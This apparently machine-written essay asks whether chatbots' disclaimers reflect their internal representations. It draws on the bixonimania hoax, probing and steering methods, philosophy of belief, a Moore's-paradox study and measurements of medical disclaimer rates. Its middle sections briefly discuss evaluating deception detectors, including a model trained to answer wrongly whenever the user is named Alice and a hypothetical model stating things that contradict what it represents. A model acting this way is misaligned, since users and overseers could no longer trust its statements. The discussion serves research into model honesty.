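# Whether a language model's written disclaimers reflect its internal representations

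## What a disclaimer is, and what the question asks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Their answers often contain disclaimers, which are sentences that limit, qualify or deny something in the question or in the answer itself. Examples are "this is not a recognised disorder", "I am not certain" and "I am an AI and have no feelings".

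When a doctor writes "this is not a real disease", readers assume that she believes it. That inference is less reliable for a language model. Developers train models on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of disclaimers, and then train them further to answer carefully. A model may write the disclaimer because something inside it carries the information that the disease is invented, or because similar disclaimers tend to follow similar questions. Researchers can now read and alter some of what happens inside a model, so they can test part of this experimentally.

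### The bixonimania case

The sentence "Bixonimania is not a real disorder" is true, because Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made bixonimania up. It supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, and supposedly came from exposure to blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team put two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review. Chris Stokel-Walker reported this in Nature in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays his findings. Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how text gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. She had expected some filter to stop the preprints.

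The clues that bixonimania was invented were obvious. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April 2024 under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It puts the condition's frequency at roughly 1 in 90,000 people and reports a detection program with 92% accuracy, which it calls impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The discussion describes the condition as very rare "and made up", and the conclusion mentions "its fictional nature". The paper names a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder. It also gives the wavelength of "blue light" as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that actually runs from green to red.

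That same April, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light and advised users to see an ophthalmologist. Perplexity, a search engine that writes out its answers, put its prevalence at one in 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*. Some of these answers were responses to direct questions about bixonimania, and others to descriptions of symptoms alone. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described symptoms, the first suggestions were conjunctivitis and allergies, and bixonimania came up only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

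People were fooled too, including in a paper in the medical journal Cureus that cited one of the preprints and treated bixonimania as an emerging condition. The editor retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to "a fictitious disease", and states that the authors disagree with the decision.

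Chatbots have also denied that bixonimania is real. Their answers were still mixed in the spring of 2026. According to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, which cites Nature, Perplexity described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made-up or fringe. A month later, Straight Arrow News ran its own check. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT did not mention bixonimania when asked about dark circles or itchy eyes, and all three denied that it was real when asked about it by name. About a month after the Nature feature, ChatGPT gave Hindustan Times columnist Anirban Mahapatra a different answer: "I don't recognize bixonimania as a standard medical or psychological term." It then guessed that the word might be a typo, slang or a joke.

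Changes in the models and on the web may explain why chatbots later identified bixonimania as a hoax. Companies had replaced the models of 2024 with newer ones. The preprint server withdrew the second paper, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), on 10 April 2026 for "fabricated and non-authentic content", and press reports about the hoax were easy to find. Many chatbots search the web and add the results to the text the model works from. Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes training data, though she also mentions live information. Search seems the more likely route for the earliest answers, which came within weeks of the first blog post, because developers usually need months to get from collecting text to releasing a model.

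Search could also explain the later denials, since a model that found the headline "fake disease" could simply repeat it. It is a poor explanation for Mahapatra's answer, because a search would probably have found the Nature feature. Neither he nor Straight Arrow News reports which model version answered or whether it had searched. The case therefore shows that chatbots produced both the claim and its denial, but not why they produced either.

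### Three readings of "not a real disorder"

For bixonimania, the phrase means that the disease does not exist. People do get sore eyes and dark eyelids, but the disease and its name were made up for a hoax.

The same words mean something else when applied to homosexuality. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the standard list of psychiatric diagnoses in the United States. The manual's second edition, published in 1968, counted homosexuality as a mental disorder. Organised protest led to the removal of that entry in 1973, as the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recounts in *You Aren't In The DSM*. Homosexuality exists but is no longer classified as an illness. If a model internally represented homosexuality as an invention, like bixonimania, its sentence would be correct but based on a false representation.

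The word "real" is also ambiguous. Aftab describes the manual as a practical tool for identifying meaningful patterns of symptoms. A person has generalised anxiety disorder in the manual's sense if they meet certain thresholds, such as excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months. Unlike rubella and Huntington's disease, the manual's categories are not disease entities with one defined cause and course. So "a real disorder" may mean one that the manual lists or one with a distinct cause, and much of what the manual lists would not meet the second, stricter standard.

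Journalists and the public use the label "AI psychosis" for people who develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots. In TechRadar's *‘They find themselves obsessed, forgoing sleep and self-care’*, the psychologist Genevieve Bartuski points out that neither the current DSM nor the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases recognises it. She finds the term a useful starting point for treatment but would not enter it in a clinical record. Jeff Clark, a psychiatrist, thinks people use it for perhaps three separate phenomena, one of them the obsessive enthusiasm of some software developers. The suffering is real, and a diagnostic manual might still adopt the term.

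To represent each case correctly, a model would need to encode that someone invented one condition, that psychiatrists removed another from a list, and that they never listed the third. But it could correctly write "not a real disorder" in all three cases if its internal state encoded only "absent from the official lists", with nothing about hoaxes or the 1973 removal. ChatGPT's phrase "made-up or fringe" covers two of these readings. The difference between them matters to someone with sore eyes, because a fringe diagnosis may still describe what patients have.

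### Disclaimers about the world, about knowledge and about the speaker

"Bixonimania is not a real disorder" is a disclaimer about the world. Its truth depends on medicine and on what Osmanovic Thunström did in 2024, not on any language model. The matching internal state in a model would carry information about the condition.

The answer Mahapatra got from ChatGPT is mostly a hedge, or a disclaimer about knowledge. "I don't recognize" concerns what information the model has, and would also be appropriate for a real disease so rare that the training text hardly mentions it. The matching internal state would therefore be something like unfamiliarity with the name, which is not evidence of a hoax. Many answers combine a hedge with a disclaimer about the world. In "probably a made-up disease", "probably" is the hedge and the rest is about the world.

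"I am an AI, not a doctor" and "I have no feelings" are disclaimers about the speaker. The first is true in every conversation a chatbot has, so a developer could attach it to each answer automatically. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence of any internal state behind it. A disclaimer about the world should appear for bixonimania but not for conjunctivitis, and a model must use some information that separates the two kinds of condition to get this right across many cases. "I have no feelings" is even harder to assess, because there is no agreed way to check it from outside.

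### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(next token | text so far). The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Bixonimania is", the model might give some probability to "indeed" and some to "not". If the program picks "indeed", the rest of the sentence will most likely agree with it. The same internal state can therefore lead to an assertion in one run and a denial in another.

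The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer revises the list using the lists for earlier tokens. These numbers are called activations, and the model uses those from the last layer to calculate the probabilities for the next token. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer revises the lists. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the model computes new activations for every text. Information about bixonimania can enter the activations from the weights, if the training text covered it, or from a web page that a search has placed in the conversation.

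A represented state is information in the activations that the model uses across different tasks, not only to produce one phrase. If a model represents bixonimania as an invention, that information should lower the probability that it writes "is a rare condition". It should also affect the answer when a user asks how common the condition is or whether to see an ophthalmologist about it.

Training comes in two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it better predicts existing text. Much of this text comes from the web, and Osmanovic Thunström had in mind Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2007. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. The bixonimania preprint contains both the claim and its denial, so a model must give some probability to each to predict that document well. In post-training, developers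 train the model further on sample conversations and on judgements of which answers are better. This stage gives a chatbot its register, or style of speaking, such as that of a cautious assistant. A model can start using a register without any change in what it represents about the topic.

The model receives a conversation as one continuous text, in which a set of fixed markers, called the chat template, separates the user's turns from the model's. Post-training conversations use the same markers, so the marker that opens the model's turn becomes a cue for the assistant's style, including disclaimers. The template is therefore one possible cause of a disclaimer, whatever the topic.

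Researchers can use two tools to look inside the model. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. To build one for this case, they would feed the model texts about real and invented diseases, record the activations h at some layer, and fit a list of numbers w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is positive for the invented diseases and negative for the real ones. They would then test the probe on disease names not used in the fitting. If it sorts those correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, though the model may not use that information when it writes.

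Steering tests whether the model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher takes a direction v, perhaps the one the probe found, and replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model is running, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. If a push towards "invented" makes "not" more probable after "Bixonimania is", that direction has some causal influence on the sentence. But the push may have changed the register as well as the content, and a model that had only become more cautious would also deny more often.

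### What the question asks

The question is which internal causes lead a model to write a disclaimer, and whether they include a representation of what the disclaimer says. A model might write "bixonimania is not a real disorder" because it represents the disease as invented, because it is unfamiliar with the name, because its search has just returned a news report saying so, or because it has a general habit of caution on medical topics. More than one of these causes may contribute to the same answer. Only the first clearly includes a representation of the sentence's content. The model could copy the claim from the news report, so a separate test is needed to determine whether it also comes to represent the disease as invented after reading the report. In philosophers' terms, a model expresses something if it produces the sentence because it represents the world that way, reports if it describes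 a state of its own because it is in that state, and merely emits words if neither kind of state is among the causes.

The first bixonimania preprint contains a human example of the contrast. Whoever wrote "This entire paper is made up" in the text did so because they knew that it was. In a second disclaimer, at the foot of the page, the publisher declares that the statements and data in all its publications are solely those of the authors. This is stock text that would be the same under a sound paper.

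## Reporting, expressing and emitting: the conceptual arguments

Every sentence a language model writes has causes inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a bottleneck at the last layer's activations for the last token. Anything that makes "not" more probable after "Bixonimania is" has to pass through it, whether it is information about the disease or a habit of phrasing. Calling a sentence "merely emitted" can therefore mean only that none of these causes is a state with the sentence's content.

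### Four ways to arrive at the same sentence

Suppose a language model writes "bixonimania is not a real disorder". In the simplest case, the model represents bixonimania as made up and writes the sentence for that reason, so the sentence expresses that internal state. If the model had represented the disease as real, it would have written something else.

The sentence can also be true by luck. The training text probably contains many exchanges in which someone asks whether an odd-sounding condition is real and is told that it is not. A model could learn to answer such questions with a stock denial. If it went only by the sound of the name, it would be right about bixonimania, but it would also deny trichotillomania, a compulsion to pull out one's own hair that is listed in the DSM.

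A register affects more of an answer than a stock phrase does. A model writing as a cautious medical assistant may deny or qualify whatever looks doubtful, without representing bixonimania as either real or invented. It would then also advise seeing a doctor and avoid naming a diagnosis. If the user asked for an answer in the voice of a chatty wellness blogger, all three features might disappear, even though the model's information about the disease had not changed.

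Finally, a model can write the sentence even though it contradicts what the model represents. Suppose a model learned from the 2024 preprints to represent bixonimania as a real eye condition, and the company running it instructs it to deny that any condition missing from an approved list is real. The model would then write that bixonimania isn't real, which is true, while representing it as real.

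Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give two reasons to be cautious about calling this lying. They discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and think it is more likely carrying out a trained response than trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. They also find that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere may be honest. The company's list could have that effect on the imagined model.

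A single answer cannot show which of these explanations is right, because each would produce the same words. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the prompt in small, controlled ways and observing how the behaviour changes. For example, a researcher could replace bixonimania with a real disease that has an equally strange name, ask for a different style, or remove the company's list.

### Looking outward and looking inward

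Someone who looks out of the window and says "it is raining" has examined the weather, not her own mind. A disclaimer about the world works the same way. To express that bixonimania is invented, a model needs information about bixonimania, and that information has to cause the words it writes, but the model does not need any information about itself.

The sentence "I am not certain whether bixonimania is real" describes the model's own state. It is a grounded report only if that state causes the sentence and the sentence would change if the state changed. But people often express doubt about obscure diseases, so a model could instead learn to write "I am not certain" after any obscure name. This hedge would usually be accurate, because models tend to know little about obscure things. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train a model thoroughly on one obscure disease. A grounded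 hedge should then disappear for that disease, while a hedge triggered by obscurity might remain.

The word "probably" is a borderline case. In "probably a made-up disease" it may express moderate confidence about the disease without describing that confidence, much as a forecaster who says "probably rain" is talking about the weather. "I am an AI, not a doctor" is about the speaker, but a model can learn it from training text, as a person can learn her blood type from a card. "I have no feelings" could also come from training text, but it would be a report only if it depended on whether the model has feelings.

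### Meaning without belief

Some philosophers deny that a chatbot's disclaimer means anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. On this view, the sentence "bixonimania is not a real disorder" would be neither true nor false when a chatbot writes it. But a person with sore eyes can learn something true by reading that sentence, which is hard to reconcile with the view. A defender could reply that the reader supplies the meaning.

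Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a less drastic way to separate meaning from belief, which is to compare language models to photocopiers or printing presses that pass on information without creating content. A photocopy of the Nature feature on bixonimania means what the feature means, although the photocopier believes nothing. Lederman and Mahowald defend extending this idea to new sentences, which may inherit their meaning from the human text a model learned from. If so, a disclaimer can be meaningful and true even if the model merely emits it.

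*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* then raises a difficulty for this picture: models can use new names for new things. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to invent a hoax disease, as Osmanovic Thunström did, and the chatbot names the disease and discusses it. No earlier human text used that name for that disease, so it is unclear where the name's reference could have come from. The paper argues that such behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing its implementation, though whether that makes the beliefs real depends on what a belief is.

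### Belief as what predicts behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer explains what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the position to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough.

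For bixonimania, the hypothesis would be that the model believes the disease is invented and wants to inform its users. This hypothesis predicts that the model will say the disease isn't real when asked, decline to say how common it is, and object to a medical paper that cites it as an emerging condition. If the model does all this, it believes that bixonimania is invented, whatever its activations look like. A stock phrase that appears only in reply to "is it real?" would not be enough, because the other predictions would fail.

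The theory makes belief testable without access to a model's internals. Smolin and Wilder's experiment infers a hidden degree of belief from some of a model's answers and uses it to predict others. But a different combination of belief and desire can predict the same denial. For example, a model might merely be unfamiliar with the name and "want" to sound careful. The phrase "sufficiently well" also leaves open how many predictions can fail before the belief should no longer be attributed, which matters for a model that denies that bixonimania exists in one run and describes it in the next.

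A deeper objection to interpretationism is that it implies two systems with the same behaviour have the same beliefs, even if one of them looks up its answers in a vast table. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* concedes that the theory gives a stark and perhaps counterintuitive picture of belief. It concludes only that anyone who gives the theory some credence, and accepts that the naming behaviour would count as evidence under it, should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs.

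Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone is enough to identify a model's beliefs. Economists can pay people in a way that rewards them for reporting their probabilities honestly. Suppose a person announces probability x that bixonimania is a hoax, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is a hoax and 1 − x² dollars if it is not. If she is 90% sure, she can expect 91 cents by announcing 0.9 but only 90 cents by announcing 1, so honesty pays more. A language model cannot receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it. But researchers have complete access to the model's activations and can change them at will, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for its beliefs there.

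### Four standards for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also examine internal representations, along with dispositions to act, and argue that models meet the main conditions for having representations. To judge whether a particular representation is belief-like, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

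Accuracy means that the tag is right on questions the model should be able to answer. A researcher would therefore start with measles, rubella and some obviously fictional diseases, and turn to bixonimania only later. But many other properties coincide with truth on such a list. A probe that seemed to separate real diseases from invented ones might instead detect whether a name is common in medical text. Herrmann and Levinstein found a related failure in other researchers' probes. These had classified statements as true or false with high accuracy, but the test statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", had included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. "Bixonimania is not a real disorder" is also a negation, so a probe with this weakness would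 be unreliable on the kind of sentence at issue.

Coherence concerns how the tags for different sentences fit together. If a model gives 0.9 to "bixonimania is invented", it should give about 0.1 to "bixonimania is not invented", about 0.9 to "someone made bixonimania up", and no more than 0.9 to "bixonimania is invented and rubella is a disease". Paraphrases used in such tests must keep the original meaning. "Bixonimania does not exist" preserves the meaning of the disclaimer, but "homosexuality does not exist" does not preserve the meaning of "homosexuality is not a disorder". A model that treated the two pairs alike would fail to distinguish an invented disease from a reclassified condition. Coherence alone is not enough, because a model could consistently represent bixonimania as real. Herrmann and Levinstein add that properties such as "most Westerners believe this" can form a coherent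 pattern without being what the model takes to be true.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the tag work across subjects. A probe trained on diseases would also have to recognise invented towns and kings. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard because it makes a representation useful to the people studying it. The disclaimer about bixonimania could express a representation that isn't uniform, if the model had a separate representation for invented diseases and used it across many questions about diseases.

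Use is the standard most relevant to the difference between expressing and emitting. A model could carry the information that bixonimania is invented and still write its denial because of a stock phrase, without using that information. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a hypothetical model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. If a model's denial similarly uses a representation of "bixonimania is invented", pushing that representation towards false should make the model more likely to state a prevalence or recommend an ophthalmologist for the condition.

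*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out a similar procedure, in which an internal state counts as a belief if it performs the functions of a belief. It is difficult to say in advance what those functions would produce. If researchers change the representation of a noun from plural to singular, they know that "is" should become more probable than "are". A belief has no such fixed effect, because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive can both use the information that bixonimania is invented and write opposite sentences.

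### Sequence prediction, bullshit and the whole hog

A sceptic may object that a text predictor cannot meet these standards. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not "really" know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. A related objection is that only creatures that act in the world and can check their thoughts against it have beliefs. A model that has only text cannot check a claim about someone's eyes by examining them, although a model with a search tool can check whether a paper has been retracted.

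Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected for reproduction rather than true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might likewise come to represent which diseases are real, because that helps it predict medical articles. The reply shows that such a representation is possible, but not that any model has one for bixonimania. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no representation that meets their standards.

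Other critics call chatbot output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, cares about the truth because he wants to hide it. The critics apply the term to everything a chatbot writes, including what happens to be right. It therefore covers both Copilot's description of bixonimania as an intriguing and rare condition and a later model's correct denial.

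The charge of indifference to truth fits a stock phrase or a register well, but someone can be indifferent to the truth and still have information about it. An advertiser, for example, may know exactly what is wrong with a product and write whatever sells it. So even if the charge is correct about what chatbots are for, it does not show that the models lack a representation of bixonimania as invented, or that such a representation plays no part in the denial. Post-training may also reward a model for using what it represents if the people who rate answers prefer accurate ones, but it may reward something else if they prefer agreeable ones.

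The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as calling ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe, desire and wonder about things. They argue that observers make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to them together. On this view, the bixonimania case is simple: Copilot falsely believed in the disease in 2024, and later chatbots knew it did not exist.

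That account works less well for a model that can assert or deny the disease depending on a random draw, because there may be no stable set of attitudes to attribute. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy of language and mind contains human-centred assumptions. But it also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a habit of treating them as human, which weakens the case for relying on observers' interpretations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Researchers do not need to resolve those disagreements before asking whether a state with the right content causes the denial.

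### Whose belief it would be

A representation also needs an owner. One set of weights can serve many conversations at the same time, and the same chatbot can speak as a cautious doctor in one and a cheerful blogger in another. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers for what a user talks to:

- the model itself
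- the hardware running it
- a virtual instance of the model, which may be spread over several machines
- a thread, which is the sequence of steps that makes up one conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours the view that the interlocutor is an entity bound to the memory of a conversation. He describes it as having "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. Goldstein argues similarly, in a comment published by pauldfr on Substack, that each conversation is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs belonging to the whole model. Congdon finds the question of where the interlocutor is physically located interesting but unproductive.

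Whether a belief belongs to the network or to a single conversation affects which answers count as inconsistent with a disclaimer. Suppose a chatbot searches the web in one conversation, finds the headline about a fake disease and denies that bixonimania is real. In another conversation it does not search, and it describes the symptoms. The two answers conflict if the belief belongs to the network, but if it belongs to the conversation, they are no more contradictory than the answers of two people who have read different newspapers. Researchers testing whether the denial expresses a belief formed during the first conversation should therefore ask follow-up questions in that conversation, but to test what the weights store, they should start a new one without search.

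Assigning beliefs to a persona, a character the model plays, complicates matters further. Smith and colleagues point out that a model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions in a fictional setting. The blogger who recommends screen breaks for bixonimania might "believe" in the disease as a character in a novel does, while the network carries the information that the disease is a hoax. Smolin and Wilder treat the question of what holds the beliefs as partly empirical, to be settled by measuring how closely the candidates' inferred beliefs agree.

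### Whether a model can assert

Asserting something means vouching for it, not just producing a true sentence. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, cite two papers on whether language models can do this. The title of Reto Gubelmann's paper (2024) describes speech acts as beyond them "for now", and the title of Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne's paper (2026) refers to "the edge of assertion".

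Philosophers disagree about what assertion requires. Under the belief norm, one should assert only what one believes, and under the justification norm, only what one has proper grounds for. Someone can break either norm and still make an assertion, as a liar does by asserting something without believing it. So a model that said bixonimania was not real while representing it as real might still be asserting, but improperly. A pupil who reads a sentence aloud from a worksheet asserts nothing, and a chatbot that copies "not a real disorder" from a search result may be closer to the pupil than to the liar.

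The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences can be true but sound absurd when asserted, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The first half expresses a belief and the second half reports not having it. Zheng and colleagues used this puzzle, known as Moore's paradox, to test what language models understand about assertion. They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with and without a reasoning stage before the answer.

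Zheng and colleagues took 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and continued each with "but that's okay" (coherent), "but I don't believe that" (Moorean) and "but it isn't" (contradictory). They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the order found in people. Rewording the Moorean sentences did not generally make them more acceptable to the models, so the models were probably not reacting to a memorised string.

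In another test, a teacher asked Robin to read a sentence from her worksheet and add a comment of her own. Robin read "The side gate is closed" and added that she did not believe it, which makes sense because she was no longer claiming the first half herself. On average, the models' acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the coherent sentence. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin was not reading, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models therefore distinguished reading from asserting, and did not simply become more lenient in a classroom setting.

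Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation in which a listener works out a speaker's situation by asking when such a speaker would choose those words:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here S(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in situation s says sentence u, P(s) is the probability of s before the listener hears u, and L(s | u) is the probability the listener gives to s afterward. If S(u | s) is zero, L(s | u) must be zero too. So if the listener thinks Robin would not have said a sentence in some situation, the listener should never conclude from hearing her say it that she is in that situation.

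To obtain S, Zheng and colleagues gave each model 12 situations and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. To obtain L, they separately gave the model each sentence and asked how likely each situation was. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a proposition but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. For example, a visitor might read that a glass walkway passed inspection and still expect the glass to give way. Nearly all the models judged that Robin might say the proposition was false, which follows the belief norm but goes against her evidence. Most of them also ruled out her saying the Moorean sentence. Yet when given that sentence and asked about the situations, the same models rated this one as likely.

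Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting avoided such mismatches in every situation. Without reasoning, a model's listener accepted the Moorean sentence in 2% to 34% of the situations where its speaker would not use it, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range was 27% to 58%.

The models' written reasoning offers a possible explanation. Zheng and colleagues used another language model to sort 1,741 reasoning texts by their steps. When the sentence came without context, the models cited a rule in 70% of the texts, either by naming Moore's paradox or by stating that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to know the paradox as a fact about certain sentences, not as a requirement on anyone who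 makes an assertion. The researchers treat the reasoning texts as further behaviour, because such texts do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. They also note that larger commercial models may differ.

The study is good evidence that these models distinguish vouching for a sentence from reading it out, but weaker evidence about how they do it. The mismatch counts against a single, consistent model of the speaker. But Zheng and colleagues asked only language models the paired rating questions, so there is no human baseline for how much inconsistency is normal.

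Every test concerned Robin, so the results don't establish whether the models themselves assert anything. Even the "speaker" ratings are predictions of what she would say, not sentences the model put forward as its own. A young child can assert that it is raining without being able to explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence, and a program with the norms of assertion written into it could judge Robin perfectly without asserting anything. A more direct test for bixonimania would check whether the model keeps to its own denial in later answers, defends it with reasons, and withdraws it when shown good evidence against it, but a trained register of politely defending and withdrawing claims could produce much of the same behaviour.

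## When deployed chatbots add disclaimers and when they leave them out

Chatbots write "I am an AI, not a doctor" in some answers and leave it out of others, although it is always true. Researchers can count disclaimers in ordinary answers to find out whether their use varies with the topic, the urgency of a medical complaint, the developer or the risk that the answer is wrong.

### The fall in medical disclaimers

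In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) compared models released between 2022 and 2025. They collected 500 medical questions that people often type into search engines, with 100 each on emergencies, medication safety, mental health, test results, and symptoms and treatment. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, each with a short question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They gave every item to each model three times, all in early 2025, so the years in the results are the models' release years.

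Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements of the model's limits, such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to consult a physician.

In answers to the text questions, the average disclaimer rate was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6% for 2023 to 1.05% for 2025. That last figure does not fit the paper's own rates for the four models released in 2025:

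| Model | Text questions | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 2.1% | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

Weighting each model and image type equally gives an average disclaimer rate for images of about 20% in 2023, close to the published figure, and about 10% in 2025. Disclaimers on images therefore seem to have halved rather than vanished, and Google's model produced nearly all of those in 2025.

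Single models also have a large effect on the yearly text averages. The 2022 average comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the nine models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight averaged about 1.3%. Rates also differed between versions of the same model. On mammograms, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 11.7% for the May 2024 version, 1.7% for the August version and zero for the November version.

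Disclaimer rates varied widely by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. A statement that it is an AI would have been equally true on both topics, and a mistake about a drug interaction can be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues suggest that company policies may focus on emotionally sensitive subjects. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a different pattern, adding disclaimers to 99% of its answers about test results.

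Across models, disclaimers were also more common for high-risk images, such as X-rays showing pneumonia, than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer in its answers for 34% of all mammograms, but for 52% of those in the category most suggestive of cancer. Every mammogram came with the same question, so the model must have used something in the image. It may have used only how serious the finding looked, and nothing about its own ability to read the image.

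### "I am not a doctor" and "see a doctor"

In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues found that 97% of answers to patients' questions advised seeing a medical professional, a figure that looks incompatible with the decline.

The researchers took 227 questions from a public collection of messages that patients had sent to online doctors. In each one, the patient described undiagnosed symptoms and mentioned no earlier consultation about them. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. In July 2025 the researchers put all 227 to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, which gave 908 answers.

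They rated each answer on a five-point scale:

1. no disclaimer and no advice to see a professional
2. a general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor"
3. advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse
4. advice to see a doctor
5. advice to do so urgently

Ratings rose with urgency for all four models. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4o gave explicit or urgent referrals in 88% to 89% of answers, and DeepSeek V3 in 74%. But the referrals did not always match the urgency of the case. GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them for low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients received no urgent referral.

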